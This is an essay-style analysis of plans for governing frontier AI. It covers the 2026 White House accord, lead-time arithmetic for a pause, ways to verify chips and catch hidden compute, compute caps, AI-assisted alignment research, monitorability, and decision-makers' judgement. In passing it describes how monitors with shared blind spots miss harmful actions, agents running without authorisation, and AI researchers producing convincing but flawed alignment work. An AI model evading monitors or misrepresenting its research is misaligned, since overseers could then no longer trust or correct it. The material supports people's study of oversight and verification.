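American companies have started to cooperate, but their agreement is voluntary. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia at the meeting.

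*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Audits may reveal that a company is being careless, but they don't limit how capable its next model can be. The accord would matter more if the US government gave it legal force, which Open Magazine says officials are considering.

Companies have also asked for more than the accord provides. In OpenAI's November proposal, Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make". Constantin lists a July statement by 1,134 staff at OpenAI and other companies among the earlier calls.

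In September, the debate in Washington was about whether government should be involved at all. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, reports that over one weekend Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium and said that companies were responsible for making AI safe. David Sacks, who shaped the administration's approach to AI, told Amodei to slow down without waiting for permission. The economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the administration was studying a kill switch but wanted the private sector to run any slowdown.

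Spencer Cox, the Republican governor of Utah, also ruled out a moratorium but wanted the federal government to play a much bigger role. Saunders adds that Congress has already written the antitrust bill that AI companies asked for. If it passes, rivals might find it easier to agree on a slower pace, which would remove one of Amodei's obstacles.

Trump's position on AI has shifted. In September, he said that whoever wins AI wins, and blamed warnings about AI on "negative forces". By early November, he was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

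A deal with China could at least answer the objection about falling behind, if each side could check the other's compliance. In September, around a state visit from China, the White House announced a hotline for AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline could help stop an accident from becoming a military crisis, and it resembles the communication channels in the early stages of MIRI's treaty. It is a start, but a country could use it without slowing its AI development.

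At the United Nations that month, most speakers wanted to go further. Aguirre's institute reports that a UN-backed scientific panel described current safeguards as "unravelling", and that Secretary-General António Guterres asked for "responsible pacing". Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, then asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

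Trump's rejection of any international scheme that week is a bigger obstacle to plans that need a global agency, such as ControlAI's, than to Plan A, in which each country regulates its own companies. An agreement between two governments still looks unlikely, but it would not require Trump to accept an international regulator.

### How lead time changes the best plan

The best plan also depends on how much cooperation is available. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, ranked plans by political will and developers' lead time. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) makes a similar comparison using two broad categories.

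The first is a global pause, hopefully lasting decades. The second, which Alexander calls Plan C, is for a world where governments fail to arrange one. The companies that take alignment seriously would pause together for as long as their joint lead over the next company lasted. They would wait until the last moment to pause, so that they could use AI on the brink of superintelligence for alignment research. Alexander calls the plan dangerous, but finds it hard to think of a better one for that situation.

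The available time depends heavily on who takes part. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critique on LessWrong, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to have a usable lead of less than a month. Scher and colleagues provide the estimates for larger groups.

| Who holds back | Time before the next competitor catches up | What it might allow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic alone | Perhaps less than a month | Extra tests and urgent repairs |
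| The United States | About six months | A short burst of alignment research |
| The United States and China | A couple of years | New methods, and time to bring in other countries |
| Every country able to compete | As long as the agreement holds | A long halt or a slow, supervised approach |

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025, and faster AI research could now shorten these periods. Progress matters as well as time, since a month with a billion capable AI researchers might be more useful than a year without them, if people could trust the results.

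Alexander wrote the post to argue against the view that careful companies should stop immediately and warn the public, whatever their rivals do. An example with invented numbers shows when his argument works. Suppose a global pause would leave a 15% chance of catastrophe, which is Kokotajlo's rough estimate for Plan A. Without a pause, the risk is 70% if a careless company leads, and lower if a careful company leads and uses its lead well. If the careful company keeps going, there is a 10% chance of a pause.

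| Situation without a pause | Risk if the careful company leads | Overall risk if it keeps going | Chance of a pause needed to justify stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month lead, alignment fairly tractable | 40% | 37.5% | 59% |
| One-month lead, alignment fairly tractable | 65% | 60% | 18% |
| Six-month lead, alignment extremely hard | 69% | 63.6% | 12% |

In the first case, the company should stop only if doing so would raise the chance of a pause from 10% to at least 59%, which is a lot to expect from one company's protest. In the second, raising the chance to 18% would be enough, because a month of lead is worth so little. In the third, the company has plenty of time but can't use it to make superintelligence safe, so even a small increase in the chance of a pause would justify stopping.

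This is why people who agree on most of the facts can recommend opposite things. Alexander's case is good if careful companies have a useful lead and alignment research can make quick progress. If CA23 is right about Anthropic's lead, the case for staying in the race is much weaker. A joint pause with other careful companies could restore it, but only if those companies stayed ahead of everyone else.

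A rough supplement to *AI 2040* tries to work out the details for a company in this position. According to *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, it covers what a responsible developer should focus on and how its decisions should change if events differ from the most likely scenario. A company that follows Anthropic's strategy needs guidance like this in advance, because a lead of a few weeks leaves no time to write it.

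In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to accelerating in order to gain lead time. He thinks Plan C is in practice the same as an openly nationalist race, because supporters of both believe that they are the good guys and should therefore get there first.

The example treats the careful company's lead as fixed, so it leaves out the effects of racing to gain one. If several companies each consider themselves the careful one, they will all speed up, possibly without any of them gaining a lead. They will reach dangerous AI sooner, which leaves governments less time to agree on a pause. A company that already has a lead can use it for safety without causing these problems, but a company that races to gain one may use up the time it wanted for safety.

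## The steps on which each plan depends

Besides the risk of running out of lead time, most plans have a single point of failure, which is a step that has no substitute and whose failure defeats the whole plan. A ship with one engine has a single point of failure. Adding a second engine removes it, unless both engines draw fuel from the same tank, because contaminated fuel could then stop both.

Suppose a plan depends on five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of working. The chance that all five work is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%. If one step has a backup that works half the time when the main method fails, that step's chance rises to 90%, but the whole plan's chance rises only to about 37%. With similar backups for all five steps, it would be about 59%.

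In practice, the steps are rarely independent. Suppose the United States and China are on good terms two-thirds of the time, and each of the five steps has a 95% chance of working when they are and a 50% chance when they aren't. Each step still works 80% of the time on average, but the chance that all five work rises to about 53%, because the failures tend to happen together.

Shared causes of failure, however, make backups less useful. A backup that fails whenever the main method fails adds nothing, so the plan with one such backup stays at 33%.

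### Finding and checking the chips

Almost every plan that involves an international agreement needs a way to verify how countries use their chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight proposals, including those from MIRI, ControlAI and Aguirre. It divides enforcement into stopping known data centres from breaking the rules, making sure new chips go only to known data centres, and finding chips that are already hidden.

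They think that, politics aside, present technology is good enough for inspecting known data centres and new chips, because inspectors could cut the power or halt production if other methods failed.

Hidden chips are the weak point, and according to the comparison, Aguirre's plan includes no measures for finding them. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner, but has found the buildings for only 15% of the total. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments with spies and sales records should be able to locate more.

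Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but they may miss smaller ones. By Scher and colleagues' estimates of chip speed, 10,000 H100s could reach MIRI's training ceiling in a little over a day but would need about three years to reach Aguirre's cap. A site that satellites miss is therefore much more likely to break MIRI's rules than Aguirre's.

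A secret project could draw on a large supply of smuggled chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) describes routes that still work, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. If all 450,000 chips were as powerful as H100s and sat in one data centre, they could reach Aguirre's cap in under a month. But they are probably scattered among many owners, so anyone planning a secret project would first have to collect them.

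If factories sent every new chip to a known site, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Every untracked chip makes that search harder, which is a good reason to start tracking chips before anyone signs an agreement.

At known sites, inspectors could install power meters outside the chips, where the owner can't tamper with them. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden computing even a perfect meter would miss. The energy each operation needs depends on the number format, the data and the voltage, all of which the owner controls. An owner can therefore use less energy on the declared work, use the energy saved for secret work, and keep the total at a level that the declared work alone would explain.

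If the hidden work fits on the machine, and ignoring uncertainty about cooling and idle power, the most it can amount to is:

*h* = *u* × (*r*<sub>max</sub> − *r*<sub>min</sub>) / *r*<sub>hidden</sub>

Here *h* is the hidden work and *u* is the declared work, both as shares of the machine's capacity. The energy that a declared operation might need ranges from *r*<sub>min</sub> to *r*<sub>max</sub>, and a hidden operation needs at least *r*<sub>hidden</sub>.

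Suppose the declared work uses half the machine's capacity, each declared operation needs between 1 and 1.5 units of energy, and a hidden operation needs 0.5. The owner could then hide work equal to half the machine's capacity. If inspectors reran the declared work and established that each operation needs between 1 and 1.05 units, the owner could hide only 5% of capacity.

Using measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues put the worst case at 1.16, meaning that the meter alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chips' entire capacity in the declared number format. Hidden work can exceed that capacity because an A100 runs faster in simpler formats. The 1.16 figure is a cautious upper limit, but a schedule designed to match the expected energy use could still hide at least 0.41 of the capacity. With the strictest extra checks, the upper limit fell to 0.059.

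If that last figure held at a site with 100,000 chips, the owner could still hide the work of 5,900. Power meters are therefore useful only alongside other methods, such as slow cables that make training difficult.

Several of those other methods are still only proposals. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters and leaves a cluster, but inspectors would still have to decide whether the recorded work was allowed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with restrictions on research, including ways to detect covert projects. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines checks on the chips, checks outside them and checks that rely on people. This combination is sensible, because a whistleblower could still report violations if a chip's security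 were flawed.

Companies that agreed to slow down would need a different kind of check. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have each company log all its computing, estimate how much went into making AI more capable, and publish the result, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify it. Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too easy to cheat, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 20% for capabilities might be using 26%. That would still be a big improvement if it had been using 60% before.

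| Method | Status | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who can switch chips off | Ready to use | Can't help with chips that nobody has found |
| Satellite searches | Reliable above about 10 megawatts | Smaller sites |
| Power meters | Measured on A100 chips | Weak without other checks |
| Recording a cluster's data traffic | Design | Doesn't settle whether the work is allowed |
| Locks and monitors built into chips | Mostly designs | A government might tamper with them |
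| Audited logs of a company's compute | Design | Executives or staff might falsify them |

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that doing research and policy work now could make later agreements cheaper to verify and ease security concerns. This work can start before anyone settles on a plan.

### Compute caps and better algorithms

A fixed cap on training compute gets weaker as researchers learn to do more with each operation. If efficiency triples every year, a given amount of compute achieves 27 times as much after three years. A developer could then stay within Aguirre's cap of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and build a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP three years earlier. To keep the rule equally strict, regulators would have to cut the cap to 3.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

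A common estimate is that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reaches this figure by comparing the cost of running open models and removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Other estimates vary widely. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds a gain of about 1.6 times a year with model size and the amount of data held constant. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly developers reduced the compute needed to match earlier models' abilities, and finds gains of 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025.

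| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain after three years | New cap needed to replace 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 4 times | 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 3 times | 27 times | 3.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 16 times | About 4,100 times | 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| 60 times | 216,000 times | 4.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> |

If gains continued at 16-fold a year, Aguirre's cap would have to fall below MIRI's present ceiling within three years, and at 60-fold it would have to fall below the level at which MIRI lets anyone train without permission. Such rapid gains may not continue, and some of them may come from training small models on the output of large ones, which Aguirre's counting rules would partly account for. Even so, a cap that regulators can't lower quickly seems unlikely to last for decades.

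*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the past progress it measures came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and that the benefits of that switch depend on scale. If future advances follow the same pattern, a small hidden project will gain less from them than a large company will, which would help regulators.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. If a regulator reviewed its cap once a year, the cap could be badly out of date soon after a discovery like that.

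A law could lower the cap automatically each year to keep up with better algorithms, but inspectors would then have to look for ever smaller clusters. Better algorithms therefore weaken both the cap and the search for hidden chips, so neither is a good backup for the other. MIRI's restrictions on research are a better backup because they slow progress in algorithms, if governments can enforce them. ControlAI's test of whether a model outperforms human workers could also help, though only after someone has trained the model.

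### Using AI to do alignment research

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the AI Futures Project all want AI to do much of the alignment research. The case for this is strong, because people working without AI's help might need far longer than any company's lead will last.

Scher and colleagues accept that the idea might work if developers were far more cautious than they are today, but they wrote in 2025 that no company had published a detailed plan for it. They also argue that it can work only if the early AIs doing the research are trying to help, or if people can get useful research from them even when they aren't. They think each condition is unlikely to hold, and that it would be hard to be confident that either does.

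People can check some alignment research fairly well. For example, a developer can put a fault into a model to test whether a new method finds it. It is much harder to check whether a method will work on a system more capable than any that exists, which is what a developer about to build such a system most needs to know.

Suppose AI researchers propose 1,000 alignment methods, of which 100 would work. Human reviewers accept 90% of the good methods, but also 20% of the bad ones because the arguments for them look convincing. They therefore accept 90 good methods and 180 bad ones, so two-thirds of the accepted methods would not work. With ten times as many AI researchers, they would accept 900 good methods and 1,800 bad ones, which is still two-thirds bad. If they accepted only 2% of the bad methods, five out of six accepted methods would work.

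In this example, improving the reviewers helps more than adding AI researchers.

A halt gives people a fallback because they can keep working on alignment for as long as it lasts. Larsen lists halts that would end after other kinds of progress, such as lie detectors, enhanced human intelligence or digital copies of human minds. These advances may be very distant, but they don't all rely on trusting an AI researcher. A developer in a race has no comparable fallback unless it is willing to stop.

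### Monitorability

If people can't judge an AI system's research, they can still watch how it behaves. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Nearly every plan that allows frontier AI relies on monitorability. OpenAI wants to base its first limit on it, Google DeepMind uses monitoring as its second line of defence, and Plan A would fill guarded data centres with expert-level AI.

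*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., May 2026) examined how oversight was likely to change, drawing partly on 25 expert interviews. It warned that the foundations of oversight would probably erode without effective intervention. The institute then began tracking those foundations when it tested frontier models before release. On 2 December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

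Monitoring can get worse for some time and still catch most harmful behaviour, so the result doesn't mean that developers have lost oversight. But the trend is bad for plans that rely more on monitoring as models become more capable. UK AISI notes that one of the recent incidents in which agents misbehaved happened during its own testing.

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, report that AI monitors are now the main oversight of agents that developers use internally, and that developers often build them from their own internal models. This creates the same problem as two engines with one fuel tank. If two independent monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions, together they miss only 1%. If they share the same blind spots, they could together miss the full 10%.

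monika_j and Hobbhahn want embedded evaluators to test whether monitors cover every internal use, whether they would detect an agent running without authorisation, and whether the monitors can be trusted. Hobbhahn's organisation, Apollo Research, has announced a pilot with OpenAI. Developers could also use monitors from other companies, as Plan A proposes.

### The judgement of a few people

Even perfect monitoring works only if the person who receives a warning acts on it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other officer usually decide whether development can continue. Under MIRI's proposed agreement, the American and Chinese governments could each block inspections on their own soil. *Superintelligence Strategy* could require a president to decide within weeks whether to sabotage a nuclear-armed state's data centres.

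The AI Futures Project warns that even if alignment is solved, a tiny group, or possibly one person, might control the superintelligences.

Dean and Larsen propose disclosures that would provide better information, but they admit that executives could lie in them and that staff could conspire without the leadership's knowledge. They hope that real legal penalties would make chief executives and boards investigate their own companies more carefully before signing.

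Another option is to make stopping easier than continuing. Suppose three people review each new model, all three must approve it, and each would wrongly approve a dangerous one 20% of the time. If they judge independently, a dangerous model gets through less than 1% of the time. If they all rely on the same misleading report from the developer, the chance could be close to 20%. Each reviewer therefore needs independent evidence.

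Under this rule, the panel will also block 27% of safe models if each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of them. That rate seems acceptable for the few models that might automate AI research, but far too high for every chatbot update.

### Critical steps and fallbacks

Larsen mentions several alternatives to Plan A that could also serve as fallbacks. For example, countries could limit their stocks of AI chips, or build frontier AI in one international project while keeping every other project well behind. The table includes these alternatives but omits political will, which every plan needs.

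| Plan or family | Critical step | Fallback, if any | Earliest sign that the step is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty halt | Inspectors find nearly all the large chip clusters | Spying, then sabotage or force against a hidden project | Sales records show many more chips than countries have declared |
| Compute caps and tool AI | Regulators lower the caps as fast as algorithms improve | Capability tests, licences and liability | A model trained well below the cap matches one trained above it |
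| *Superintelligence Strategy* | States see a dangerous project in time to stop it | Threats against targets outside AI, which could start a war | Intelligence agencies can't agree on how far a rival has automated AI research |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Countries detect serious cheating and are willing to destroy the compute built up during the deal | A halt, limits on chip stocks or one international project | Governments let small violations go unpunished |
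| Scientists' roadmaps | Governments turn warnings into binding limits | "Extreme governance measures" that the scientists don't describe | A model fails a serious safety test and no restriction follows |
| OpenAI | Staff can monitor each new model well enough to know when to stop | A pause, which only OpenAI can order | Monitors catch fewer deliberately planted faults in each new model |
| Anthropic | Its leaders stop in time, even under pressure from rivals | A law that lets the government block training, if Congress passes one | The company shortens its waiting period or starts to make exceptions |
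| Google DeepMind | AI systems are trustworthy enough to help align their successors | Monitoring and restricted access, which can limit harm but can't produce good alignment research | Expert reviewers can't agree on whether the AI's alignment research is correct |
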